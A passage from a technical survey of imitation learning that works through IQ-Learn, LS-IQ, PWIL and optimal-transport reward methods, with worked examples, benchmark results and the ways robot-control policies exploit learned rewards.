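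Suppose a critic gives a value of 10 to an expert driver's action. In the next state, the car can stay in its lane, which the critic values at 9, or swerve, which it values at 7. The value of the next state is then V(s′) = log(e⁹ + e⁷) = 9.13. At γ = 0.99, the implied reward for the driver's action is 10 − 0.99 × 9.13 = 0.96. The values 9 and 7 also determine the policy, which keeps the car in its lane with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷) = 0.88.

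IQ-Learn is closely related to behavioural cloning. Its offline version estimates the starting-state term as the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the demonstrations. Without the penalty, the objective then reduces to the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), which is what cloning maximises. Adding the penalty gives the regularised cloning objective behind SQIL, except that the penalty covers only the expert's steps.

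IQ-Learn also keeps the V(s₀) term that SQIL drops. At the fork where the expert turns left 80% of the time, the episode ends after the turn, so the implied reward is Q itself. With c = 0.5, the best reward for each turn is 1 minus the ratio of the policy's frequency to the expert's. The policy ends up turning left 68% of the time, compared with 57% under SQIL's default settings, and the implied rewards are 0.15 for left and −0.60 for right. The entropy bonus causes the remaining gap from the expert's 80%. With an entropy weight of 0.01, which Garg and colleagues used on several tasks, the policy would turn left 79.8% of the time.

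The single peak is a property of the Q-values, not of the weights of the neural network that represents them, so training may not reach the best solution. Combining several Q-functions can remove this property. In *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) extended IQ-Learn to teams of agents, each with its own Q-function. They proved that the problem keeps its single peak if the networks that combine the agents' values and rewards are convex and never decreasing.

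### What "non-adversarial" means

IQ-Learn has the same solution as the max-min problem it came from, a saddle point where changing only the reward or only the policy can't improve the result for the one changed. Garg and colleagues prove that switching from rewards to Q-functions preserves this saddle point, so "non-adversarial" describes how training reaches it. GAIL alternates between training two networks, one to increase an objective and the other to decrease it. When there are few possible actions, such as the buttons of a game, IQ-Learn can calculate the policy's best response exactly and has to train only the Q-function.

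For continuous actions, the sum over all actions in the formula for V becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network with SAC, and again alternates between two updates:

1. With the policy held fixed, adjust the Q-function to raise the objective.
2. With the Q-function held fixed, move the policy towards exp(Q), which lowers the objective.

This method still trains two networks against each other, though the training is better behaved than GAIL's. The SAC update always moves the policy closer to its best response, so Garg and colleagues argue that the procedure converges to the saddle point given enough steps. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) derives IQ-Learn differently, from a reinforcement-learning problem in which every reward is zero and the policy is penalised only for departing from the expert's occupancy. In this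 derivation, too, the policy maximises an objective that the Q-function minimises.

ValueDICE, an earlier method from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019), also learns a policy without explicit rewards. Its policy follows the gradient of the shared objective, but Garg and colleagues show that this gradient can lead away from the best response. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identify another problem: the objective contains the logarithm of an average, and estimates of it from small batches are biased. If two equal-sized batches have averages of 1 and 9, the logarithm of the overall average is 1.61, but the average of the two logarithms is 1.10. Sun and colleagues add that when demonstrations are few, ValueDICE mixes in samples from the replay buffer, which changes the problem it is solving.

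Arenz and Neumann's O-NAIL (2020) replaced ValueDICE's policy update with the SAC update. Al-Hafez and colleagues describe O-NAIL as a special case of IQ-Learn that minimises a different divergence.

Eliminating the policy also creates problems. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, examine IQ-Learn's objective without the entropy bonus and reward penalty. What remains is the average of Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′) over the demonstrations, which is never above zero. A Q-function equal to zero everywhere reaches that maximum but gives no reason to prefer any action, much like a discriminator stuck at 0.5. The objective also has sharp corners where two actions tie for the highest Q-value. Moulin and colleagues argue that this is why IQ-Learn depends heavily on regularisation, and they see no clear way to derive a performance guarantee from its objective.

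Their alternative, SPOIL, is explicitly a two-player game between a critic and the policy. In each round, the critic finds the Q-function that most favours the expert over the current policy, and the policy then shifts slightly towards the actions to which that function assigns high values. The method comes with a guarantee if the critic's family of functions contains the true Q-function of every policy. The policy must then do nearly as well as the expert according to every function in the family, including the true one, so it cannot succeed by exploiting a single critic's errors. Halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrated steps when the Q-functions are linear in known features, and about 16 times as many in the general case.

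The neural-network version approximates the critic's best response with one gradient step per round, so the guarantee does not apply to it. On three simple control tasks, it performed about as well as IQ-Learn. Moulin and colleagues compared the best policy each method found, so their results would not show any later collapse.

### The implied reward is a rescaled discriminator output

With a penalty on the expert's steps alone, the best implied reward for a given policy is

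r = (1/(2c)) × (1 − d_π/d_E)

The reward falls as the policy visits a pair more often, so it corrects itself as GAIL's does. At c = 0.5, the reward is −99 for a pair the policy visits 100 times as often as the expert does, and it falls without bound where the expert never goes. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that such unbounded rewards make training unstable. Garg and colleagues had already dealt with the instability in practice by also penalising rewards on the policy's steps, but their theory did not cover that change.

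LS-IQ, short for least squares inverse Q-learning, starts by analysing this modified penalty. If the two datasets have equal weight, a single state-action pair contributes

d_E(r − cr²/2) − d_π(r + cr²/2)

to the objective. Completing the square turns this into −(c/2)[d_E(r − 1/c)² + d_π(r + 1/c)²], plus a term that does not depend on r. Maximising the objective therefore means fitting the implied reward to a fixed target of r_max = 1/c on the expert's steps and r_min = −1/c on the policy's. Since the implied reward is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], the objective is a squared Bellman error with constant labels, like SQIL's but with 1/c and −1/c in place of 1 and 0.

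The best fit to both targets is

r* = (1/c) × (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π)

GAIL's optimal discriminator D* is d_E/(d_E + d_π), so r* equals (2D* − 1)/c. Al-Hafez and colleagues note the same connection in the loss, which at c = 1 differs from the discriminator loss of a least-squares GAN only by an entropy term. A least-squares GAN is an image generator whose discriminator fits numerical targets instead of estimating probabilities. The table compares the two penalties at c = 0.5.

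| Policy's visits relative to the expert's | D* | Penalty on expert's steps only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.91 | 0.9 | 1.64 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.09 | −9 | −1.64 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | −99 | −1.96 |
| Expert never visits | 0 | No floor | −2 |

The second penalty keeps every reward between −2 and 2. As with SQIL, the reward is still updated even though the labels are constant, and the critic serves as a discriminator.

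Penalising the policy's steps also makes the penalty depend on the policy, so exp(Q) is no longer the policy's exact best response. The exact response also accounts for a bonus of (c/2)r² per step, which Al-Hafez and colleagues train an additional critic to estimate. The extra critic made little difference in their tests. One possible reason is that r + (c/2)r² increases with r throughout the permitted range, so the bonus does not change which single step is better.

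### How a policy exploits the critic

Al-Hafez and colleagues note in their proof of the formula for r* that the reward can take any value on state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, because those pairs don't affect the objective. A discriminator's output is unconstrained on the same pairs. In IQ-Learn, the network's extrapolation of Q determines the reward there, and the policy is trained to favor actions with high Q.

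Suppose the critic in the driving example wrongly values the untried swerve at 11 instead of 7. The policy then swerves with probability 0.88. V(s′) rises from 9.13 to 11.13, and the implied reward for the expert's preceding action falls from 0.96 to −1.02, although that action has not changed. Training then raises the value of the expert's action to bring its reward back towards the target, so the error spreads to a demonstrated state, as it can in SQIL.

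An overestimated action value is hard to detect from the Q-function alone. When a method has an explicit reward, we can check whether the critic's values are consistent with it. In IQ-Learn, every Q-function is consistent with the reward it implies, so this check can't distinguish an overestimated action from one that should have a high reward.

If the policy can act in the environment, it will eventually try the swerve. In the version with both penalties, the new step's target of −1/c will then lower the value. Garg and colleagues showed the benefit of such experience in a small environment with a state that the single demonstration never reached. Behavioural cloning often chose the wrong action there and scored 54 out of 100, while SQIL and online IQ-Learn both scored 100.

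The offline version trains without this experience. Its objective lowers the value of actions the expert did not take in states the expert visited, because those actions raise V(s) without raising the expert's Q(s, a). Nothing constrains the values in states outside the demonstrations. Sikchi and colleagues warn that maximising a Q-function offline can lead to actions the data do not cover. Their method, ReCOIL, estimates the maximum only from actions in the dataset.

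ReCOIL also learns from extra recordings of poor or mixed quality without training a discriminator to sort them. It mixes the same recordings into both the policy's occupancy and the expert's, then matches the two mixtures. The mixtures are equal only when the policy's occupancy equals the expert's, whatever the recordings contain.

In the 2023 experiments, ReCOIL had one labelled demonstration and a large mixed dataset. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a dataset of mostly random behaviour, ReCOIL scored 108 and offline IQ-Learn scored 2, while the expert scored 111. IQ-Learn's low score is weak evidence that its policy was exploiting its critic, because its objective has no natural way to use the mixed dataset. On a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, IQ-Learn scored 14, the same as cloning the single demonstration, while cloning the whole dataset scored 91, so much of the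 difference on that task evidently came from the data.

### Exploding values and the cost of fixing them

An implied reward can look reasonable even when the Q-values behind it are far too large. Adding 100 to every Q-value also adds 100 to V(s′), so at γ = 0.99 each reward rises by only 1. Some errors don't change the rewards at all. If the values are too high by 1 in one state, by 1/0.99 in the next, and so on, every reward along the path stays the same, but the error reaches about 152 after 500 steps. Al-Hafez and colleagues observe that the expert's data do not determine the scale of the Q-function unless a demonstration reaches an end state, which recordings of walking or running often don't.

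LS-IQ's first remedy is to clip its targets. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, every correct Q-value must lie between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this range is −200 to 200, and LS-IQ clips its targets to this range. In a test on Humanoid without clipping, Q-values exploded in some runs, and results varied widely between runs. Some runs with enormous Q-values still performed reasonably well, which is possible because the policy depends only on the differences between the Q-values of actions.

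Clipping limits how large an error can become, but a policy can still exploit errors within the clipping range. For example, clipping does not correct an in-range estimate of 150 for an untried action whose correct value is −200.

The second remedy is a fixed target for the expert's steps. If every step of an endless demonstration earned r_max, each would have a value of r_max/(1 − γ), or 200 in this example. LS-IQ trains the critic towards that number instead of towards r_max plus the estimated value of the next state. This fixes the scale of the Q-function and stops errors in the estimated values of later states from spreading to the demonstrated steps. In the 2023 tests, the fixed target improved performance considerably. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the critic towards the expert's data, that they had not measured this bias, and that the justification for the target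 is only intuitive.

A simple calculation suggests that the fixed target also weakens self-correction. Take a step that leads back to the same state, such as a pause, and leave out the entropy bonus. A share D* of the critic's samples for that step come from the expert, with a target of 200. The rest come from the policy, with a target of −2 + 0.99Q. The value settles where

Q = 200D* + (1 − D*)(−2 + 0.99Q)

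The table compares the solution with the value under the ordinary target, which is r*/(1 − γ).

| Policy's visits relative to the expert's | Ordinary target | Fixed expert target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 196 |
| 2 times | −67 | 192 |
| 10 times | −164 | 164 |
| 200 times | −198 | −67 |
| Expert never visits | −200 | −200 |

Compared with correct imitation, pausing ten times as often as the expert lowers the value of the pause by 164 with the ordinary target, but by only 32 with the fixed target. The fixed target still heavily penalises behaviour that the expert never shows, once the policy has tried it, but gives the policy much less reason to stop overusing something the expert did occasionally. LS-IQ's fixed target brings the reward closer to a test of whether behaviour is within the expert's support, as a low λ does in SQIL.

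### Benchmark results

In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported that IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid with a single demonstration, close to the expert's 5,313, while ValueDICE scored 645 and GAIL 233. On Ant, a four-legged body, IQ-Learn scored 4,363 and GAIL 2,299. IQ-Learn also reached or came close to expert scores on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders with 20 demonstrations. In a longer run on HalfCheetah, it stayed stable, while ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates.

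These results show that IQ-Learn can learn from very little data. They tell us less about exploitation, because a score of 233 on Humanoid is close to the 123 that random actions earn, and a policy that barely moves has not learned to exploit its discriminator. With ten demonstrations, GAIL scored only 372, while plain cloning reached 2,057. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had matched the expert on a humanoid in 2016, so the failure may be due more to the implementation, the training budget or the small number of demonstrations than to adversarial training itself.

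In 2023, Al-Hafez and colleagues reimplemented the methods in one software framework, which makes their comparison more even. They tested two variants of IQ-Learn that estimate the policy's expected reward differently. One adds up implied rewards on the policy's own steps, while the other uses the cancellation from the derivation and works with state values. The first variant did poorly on Walker, Hopper and Atlas (a simulated humanoid robot), where a fall ends the episode. They suspect that it did not penalise such endings enough. LS-IQ matched or beat all the other methods, including GAIL and SQIL.

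The difference was larger when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. IQ-Learn substitutes actions drawn from its own policy, and one of its variants did not converge on any task. LS-IQ, which trains a second network to infer the action from two successive states, scored about as well as it did with the expert's actions.

### Why correlation does not test for exploits

Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn's implied rewards with the environments' true rewards. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper and CartPole, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, they measured 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. ReCOIL's rewards later reached 0.98 on the same task. These correlations suggest that the rewards capture much of what the expert was trying to do.

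A policy can exploit a learned reward that correlates strongly with the true reward, because the correlation averages over the sampled episodes while the policy is optimised to find the highest-scoring behaviour. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right for 999 of 1,000 episodes, whose true rewards lie between −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining episode has a true reward of −3, but the learned reward gives it 4. The correlation is still about 0.98, yet a policy that maximised the learned reward would choose one of the worst episodes. If that episode were missing from the sample, the correlation would be perfect.

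The correlation on Hopper also compares totals for whole episodes. The robot accumulates more of both rewards when it stays upright longer, so part of the correlation may reflect episode length. A better test would be to train a new policy on the recovered reward for a long time and check whether its true performance eventually falls.

### An exploit in a drone controller

Later work on drones is a practical example of a reward that needed correction by hand. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) used LS-IQ to train a drone to fly quickly between obstacles, guided by a depth camera. The expert was a planning program that had access to a full map and supplied about 100,000 short trajectories in simulation.

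In the first experiments, r_max was 2 and r_min was −2. The drone earned high rewards for reaching states that end an episode, even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. LS-IQ's bounds on the reward did not prevent this, because the misplaced rewards were within the permitted range. Kim and colleagues lowered r_max to 0 and calculated the values of end states directly instead of estimating them with the critic.

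In the densest simulated forest, the revised system flew an average of 40 metres, compared with 19 for a version with LS-IQ's original treatment of end states. Kim and colleagues report that the original version favoured speed over avoiding collisions. Since they made both changes together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The revised policy also worked on a real drone without further training and averaged 7 metres per second in forests and around buildings.

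## Rewards from optimal transport distances

SQIL and IQ-Learn rely on a network to extrapolate scores for behaviour the policy hasn't tried. A transport distance scores that behaviour by a rule that gives states lower rewards the further they are from the demonstrations. If the expert robot walks at 1.3 metres per second, running at 3 is 1.7 away and shuffling at 0.2 is 1.1 away, so running scores worse than shuffling before the policy has tried either. A policy can still exploit whatever the distance leaves out, which in the published failures is usually the order of events or an object that barely affects the distance.

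### Moving earth into holes

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material at the lowest cost. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain it with an image of earth and holes. Each step of the policy's episode is a pile of earth, and each demonstrated step is a hole. With T policy steps and D demonstrated steps, every pile weighs 1/T and every hole holds 1/D, so the earth exactly fills the holes. A coupling θ is a plan for the move, where θ_ij is the amount that goes from pile i to hole j. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

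W = min over θ: Σ θ_ij d(x_i, y_j)

Here x_i is a step of the policy, y_j is a step of the expert, and the ground cost d measures how far apart two steps are.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, has the same value for any two distributions that do not overlap. If the expert always moves at 1.3 metres per second, the divergence is the same for a robot that always moves at 0.2 as for one that always moves at 1.2, but the Wasserstein distances are 1.1 and 0.1. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) gives this difference as the main reason for using optimal transport in imitation learning, since an untrained policy often visits states that the expert never did.

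The formula above is the primal form. An equivalent dual form replaces the plan with a scoring function f, whose value may change by at most 1 per unit of distance:

W = max over f: E_E[f] − E_π[f]

*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to be f and uses its output as the reward. Training alternates between this network and the policy, so the method is adversarial in the same sense as GAIL. The paper also shows that its general objective becomes GAIL's when the ground cost is constant and so contains no information about how far apart two states are.

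The limit on f shrinks blind spots but doesn't remove them. If the expert moves at 1.3 metres per second and the policy at 0.2, the best f scores the expert's speed 1.1 higher than the policy's. Without data at 3 metres per second, f can take any value there within 1.7 of the expert's score, so it may rank running above walking until retraining corrects it. In the primal form, the ground cost alone determines the distance from 3 to 1.3, so that distance can't vary in this way.

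A method that uses the primal form can still be adversarial. Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL), as Zhu and colleagues describe it, finds the coupling with a fast approximate solver. It measures the distance between policy and expert using features from a network, and trains that network to maximize the distance. The solver also adds an entropy term that spreads the mass of each policy sample over several expert samples. Unless the method subtracts the bias from this term, the loss still has a nonzero gradient when the policy already matches the expert.

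### How PWIL scores an episode

Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), the method of Dadashi and colleagues, has no reward network to train. Finding the cheapest plan requires the whole episode, so PWIL builds a cheaper-to-compute plan as the episode unfolds:

1. Start the episode with every hole empty.
2. When the policy takes a step, move its earth to the nearest hole that has room. If that hole fills up, put the rest in the next nearest.
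3. Multiply each amount of earth by the distance it travelled, add up the results, and convert this cost into a reward.

If the number of policy steps, T, equals the number of expert steps, D, each policy step uses up the nearest unused expert step. If T is larger, one expert step can be matched to several policy steps. In most of their 2020 experiments, Dadashi and colleagues kept only one in 20 demonstrated steps. A 1,000-step demonstration then leaves 50 expert steps, each with room for 20 steps of a 1,000-step policy episode.

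This plan is greedy because it picks the best match at each step without considering later steps. In an example from the paper, the policy's second state is matched to the nearest free expert state, so its third state has to be matched to one further away. The greedy plan has a transport cost of 7, while the optimal plan has a cost of 5. The greedy cost can never be below the true distance, so the approximation can underrate good imitation, but a policy can't achieve a low greedy cost while staying far from the expert.

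For the simulated bodies, the reward for a step is

r = 5 exp(−5u)

where u is the average distance that the step's earth travels, divided by the square root of the number of state and action coordinates. Because PWIL measures each coordinate in units of the expert's standard deviation, u is roughly the typical deviation per coordinate. The reward is 5 for a perfect match, 3.03 at u = 0.1, 0.41 at u = 0.5 and 0.03 at u = 1.

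The exponential changes what the policy optimises. Two steps with u = 0.2 earn a total of 3.68, while one step with u = 0 and one with u = 0.6 earn 5.25, although their total distance is 50% greater. A policy can therefore gain by matching some of the expert's steps closely and others poorly. The exponential also flattens the reward far from the demonstrations, where transport was supposed to help. At u = 2, the reward is about 0.0002.

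### Loitering costs reward, but reversing does not

Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2 in that order, and the reward compares positions only. The table gives the total distance for several three-step episodes, leaving out the constant weight of 1/3 per step.

| Positions visited | One policy step per expert state | Nearest expert state, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
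| 1, 1, 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that stays at 0 fills the hole there with its first step. Its second step has to use the hole at 1 and its third the hole at 2, so the cost per step rises from 0 to 1 to 2. Without the capacity limit, every step would match position 0 at zero cost, and the policy could loiter there, as it can under rewards based only on support. Dadashi and colleagues tested this by giving the holes unlimited capacity, and performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah.

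The limit holds only if all the mass has to be moved. Zhu and colleagues describe a variant called partial transport, which moves only a fixed share of the mass and so tolerates incomplete or faulty demonstrations. If the share is one third, the policy that stays at 0 again has a transport distance of zero, because its other two steps don't need a match.

The reversed path, 2, 1, 0, has a transport cost of zero even with the capacity limit, because each position still matches a separate, identical expert position. The same problem arises in a task such as opening a drawer and then closing it. Including actions in the comparison helps. Suppose the expert's actions are +1, +1 and 0, and the reversed policy's are −1, −1 and 0. If the ground cost is the difference in position plus the difference in action, the reversed path has a transport cost of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Including velocities or comparing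 pairs of consecutive states would also help. However, video demonstrations contain no actions, and a single frame often doesn't show which way things are moving.

### A frozen rule with a history-dependent reward

PWIL scores each episode with a rule derived only from the demonstrations, and training never changes that rule. The reward for a particular state still varies, because it depends on which holes earlier steps have filled. In the example, position 0 earns the full reward on the first visit and less on the second. Dadashi and colleagues therefore call the reward non-stationary, as in adversarial methods, but also say they derive it offline.

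PWIL's capacity limit corrects overuse within an episode, much as GAIL's discriminator corrects it over the course of training. But the capacity resets at the start of each episode, so an episode that exploits the ground cost earns the same return every time the policy repeats it. PWIL therefore does not correct itself over training as GAIL and SQIL do.

The reward's dependence on history also makes the critic harder to train. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but PWIL's reward also depends on which expert state-action pairs have already been matched in the episode. The policy's inputs don't include this information, so the critic has to average over different rewards for the same observed state and action.

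Scoring each episode separately can also distort how often the policy takes each action. In the earlier fork example, the expert turns left 80% of the time and each episode contains one turn. PWIL compares that turn with all the demonstrated turns. A left turn differs from 20% of them and a right turn differs from 80%, so turning left always earns more reward and the best policy turns left every time. Some later methods compare an episode only with the closest demonstration. Both turns then match a demonstration exactly and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't keep their frequencies at 80:20.

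### PWIL's results in 2020

Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with DAC, the discriminator-based method of Kostrikov and colleagues, on six simulated bodies, with ten random seeds for each. PWIL's final scores were higher on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, about the same on Walker, and lower on Reacher. DAC learned faster than PWIL on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher, although some simplified versions of PWIL learned faster than DAC on HalfCheetah and Ant.

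On Humanoid, PWIL scored more than 7,000 on average with a single demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues say that an agent with this score runs, whereas one that scores 5,000, which other work counts as success, stands. IQ-Learn's lower Humanoid score can't be fairly compared with PWIL's, because the expert it imitated also scored well below 7,000.

DAC did poorly on Humanoid even after a search over 729 configurations, only seven of which averaged more than 1,000. PWIL's reward has two settings, and Dadashi and colleagues tried three values of each. This is strong evidence that PWIL's reward is easier to tune. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, for the same reason that GAIL's low Humanoid scores in the IQ-Learn study are.

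PWIL also used a second source of reward. Before training, Dadashi and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 50,000 copies of expert steps, all labelled with the maximum reward of 5. Leaving out these copies significantly reduced performance on Walker and Ant. The labels resemble SQIL's, but PWIL gives the policy's own near-perfect steps almost the same reward as the expert's, so it avoids SQIL's conflicting labels.

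The study also measured the exact Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations during training. PWIL ended closer to the expert than DAC in every environment except HalfCheetah, where they were similar, and Reacher, where DAC was closer. This measurement is useful in practice because it doesn't require the true reward. However, it favours PWIL, which trains on an approximation of the same distance, and it misses whatever the reward misses.

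### When the distance misses what matters

The quality of a transport reward depends on its ground cost. For example, a knee's angle might have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians in the demonstrations, while its angular velocity has a standard deviation of 5 radians per second. Plain Euclidean distance treats an error of 0.5 in either one as equally serious, although that error is five standard deviations for the angle and only a tenth of one for the velocity. PWIL corrects for this by using a standardised distance. When Dadashi and colleagues removed the standardisation, performance dropped significantly on every body except Hopper.

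Pixel differences are a poor measure of how similar two scenes are, so methods that learn from video compare features instead. For a task in which a robotic hand opens a door, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align matching moments in 25 human demonstrations. The network reduced each image to a vector of 32 numbers, and PWIL used the Euclidean distance between these vectors. The policy learned to open the door consistently, even though the door's position changed between episodes.

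Features from a general-purpose network can miss the object that defines the task. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took its features from a network trained to classify photographs. When the task was to put a brown block into a hole with a robot arm, the policy reproduced the arm's movement but left the block behind. The block was almost the same colour as the table, so its absence hardly changed the features. In other failed episodes, the arm made roughly the right movements without gripping the door handle, touching the knob or picking up the stick.

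In these cases the policy earns reward for moving the arm like the expert even though it fails at the task. Retraining the reward on the policy's behaviour would not help if the features are the same with and without the block.

A failure can look like a success in the camera image itself, before any network processes it. In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) trained a real robot arm on 14 tasks using regularised optimal transport (ROT). Its success rate was much lower on two of them, putting a peg into a small box and pressing a switch. They suggest that the images did not show clearly whether the peg was in the box or behind it, or whether the switch was down, and propose more cameras or touch sensors.

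With one human demonstration and an hour of practice per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials overall, compared with 36.1% for behavioural cloning and 14.6% for a version of ROT that used a discriminator in place of the transport reward. The discriminator version had started from the cloned policy, so training made it worse. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning in the early phase, and an hour may have been too short.

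The transport reward only partly explains ROT's success. ROT also starts from a cloned policy and keeps pulling it back towards cloning, with a strength equal to the share of states in which the critic prefers the cloned action. Without that pull, an untrained critic quickly undoes what cloning achieved, and the transport reward brought only marginal gains. In the study's 20 simulated tasks, the strongest baseline was the plain transport method, based on SIL, on 12 tasks and DAC on the other eight. Transport's advantage over DAC was therefore much smaller there than the robot results suggest.

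### Rewards for skipping the hard part

A policy can also earn a high reward by failing an early step and imitating the later ones. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. The policy learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and then move its empty gripper to the basket. Most of the later frames resembled the demonstration, apart from the missing ball.

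During training, the arm sometimes lifted the ball. Those episodes received more reward in the first few steps but much less later, because the arm then dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket. The critic therefore learned to value sweeping the ball away above lifting it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the first part of the demonstration, the same method quickly learned to grasp the ball, so grasping itself was not too hard.

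Complete imitation would still earn the highest reward in this task. The sweep is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it make the reward worse, and the policy gets stuck there. Automatic discount scheduling (ADS) therefore leaves the reward alone and changes how much later rewards count. It estimates the number of steps, k, that the policy has mastered, and sets the discount factor to

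γ = 0.2^(1/k)

When the policy has mastered ten steps, γ is 0.85 and a reward at step 100 counts for about a ten-millionth of its value, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving the empty gripper to the basket. When it has mastered 100 steps (k = 100), γ is 0.98 and the later steps count again.

To estimate k, ADS finds the most similar demonstration frame for each frame of the policy's episode and checks whether the matches move forward in time. If the matching frames are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 7, the longest increasing sequence, allowing gaps, has five frames. ADS increases k when this number is at least 90% of the number obtained by matching two demonstrations in the same way. The reward itself still doesn't take the order of events into account.

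Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, with ten demonstrations each. ADS had the best final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster on eight. It also beat every fixed discount factor they tried, from 0.9 to 0.99.

Fu and colleagues later found a smaller benefit from ADS in a harder setting, with two demonstrations and a goal that moved between episodes. Across nine Meta-World tasks, the plain transport reward averaged 27.8% success at γ = 0.99 and 35.5% at γ = 0.9, while ADS averaged 35.9%. On the basketball task, the fixed discount of 0.9 reached 76.6%, while ADS reached only 42.2%. Two demonstrations give ADS only one pair to estimate normal progress, which may explain part of the difference.

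### Putting the order of events back

Fu and colleagues point out that if the expert waits in one state and then moves to another, a plain transport reward can't distinguish this from moving to the second state and coming back. Their method, TemporalOT, changes the reward in two ways. It compares runs of three frames instead of single frames, and it lets a policy step match only expert steps that are at most ten steps earlier or later in the episode.

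With the second change, the reversed path in the earlier example no longer has zero cost. If each step can match only expert steps at most one step away in time, the first step of the path 2, 1, 0 can't match the expert's last step, and the lowest-cost permitted plan costs 4. If steps can match up to two steps away, the window covers the whole episode and the cost returns to 0. With TemporalOT's window of ten, a policy can still swap events that are close together, although comparing runs of frames discourages this.

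TemporalOT averaged 61.1% success on the nine tasks and beat ADS on eight. It used a discount factor of 0.9, so the fairest comparison is with the plain reward's 35.5% at the same discount. The table shows some of the individual success rates in per cent. The last column is for a policy trained on the true goal, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Plain transport, γ = 0.9 | ADS | TemporalOT | True reward |
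|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 76.6 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Push the bottle with a stick | 48.8 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Open the door | 30.2 | 52.0 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Push a cylinder | 7.0 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Lock the door | 2.8 | 3.2 | 33.4 | 86.2 |
| Open the window | 22.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 | 85.6 |

On the first three tasks, a policy acting at random almost never succeeds, so the true reward gives it nothing to learn from, and TemporalOT's advantage comes from the demonstrations. On the last two, random attempts succeed often enough for the policy to learn from the true reward, and training on it beats TemporalOT by a wide margin. Since the policy can solve these tasks, TemporalOT's shortfall probably comes from the transport reward.

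The time window assumes that the policy moves at about the expert's speed, so a policy that is right to work more slowly would lose reward. Fu and colleagues tested this assumption with faster demonstrations, which they made by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. Success on the basketball task fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They attribute the fall to the loss of important frames, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed.

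Other methods account for time in the ground cost. Zhu and colleagues describe one called AILOT, which compares both the states themselves and where they lead a few steps later. This distinguishes a gripper moving toward the ball from one moving back, even when both are in the same position. The survey nevertheless concludes that a poor ground cost or weak alignment in time is still the main way transport rewards go wrong.

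### Transport rewards that change with the policy

Unlike PWIL, several transport methods use a reward rule that changes during training. ROT measures distance in features from the policy's own image network, so the ground cost changes as the policy learns. To limit the resulting instability, Haldar and colleagues compute rewards with an older copy of the network, which they update every 20,000 steps. The reward rule changes with the policy's network and is not designed to respond to exploits, so there is no reason to expect these changes to correct one.

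The reward in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* by Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) responds directly to the policy's behaviour. The paper uses motion recordings to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, and it first describes a fault in a simpler transport reward. That reward averages the expert poses that the coupling matches to the policy's current motion, and it increases as the policy gets closer to the average. If half the matched poses have the left leg 30 degrees forward and half have it 30 degrees back, the left leg hangs straight down in the average pose. The policy then gets the highest reward for standing still, even though none of the matched poses show this.

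The same problem can arise when a method combines several demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that compares an episode with all the demonstrations jointly, which in theory amounts to comparing it with their transport average, or barycentre. This improved results when demonstrations were diverse, but if one demonstration passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their barycentre goes through the tree.

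Zou and colleagues instead train a network to score every motion, using paths from the policy's recent motions to the expert's. One part of the score measures closeness to the expert. For two equally likely expert poses at −a and a, this part has a low point midway between them if the smoothing in the coupling is weaker than a². A second part subtracts a similar measure of closeness to the policy's own recent motions, so behaviour scores lower as the policy repeats it. After each batch of experience, the network retrains 128 times before the policy learns from that batch.

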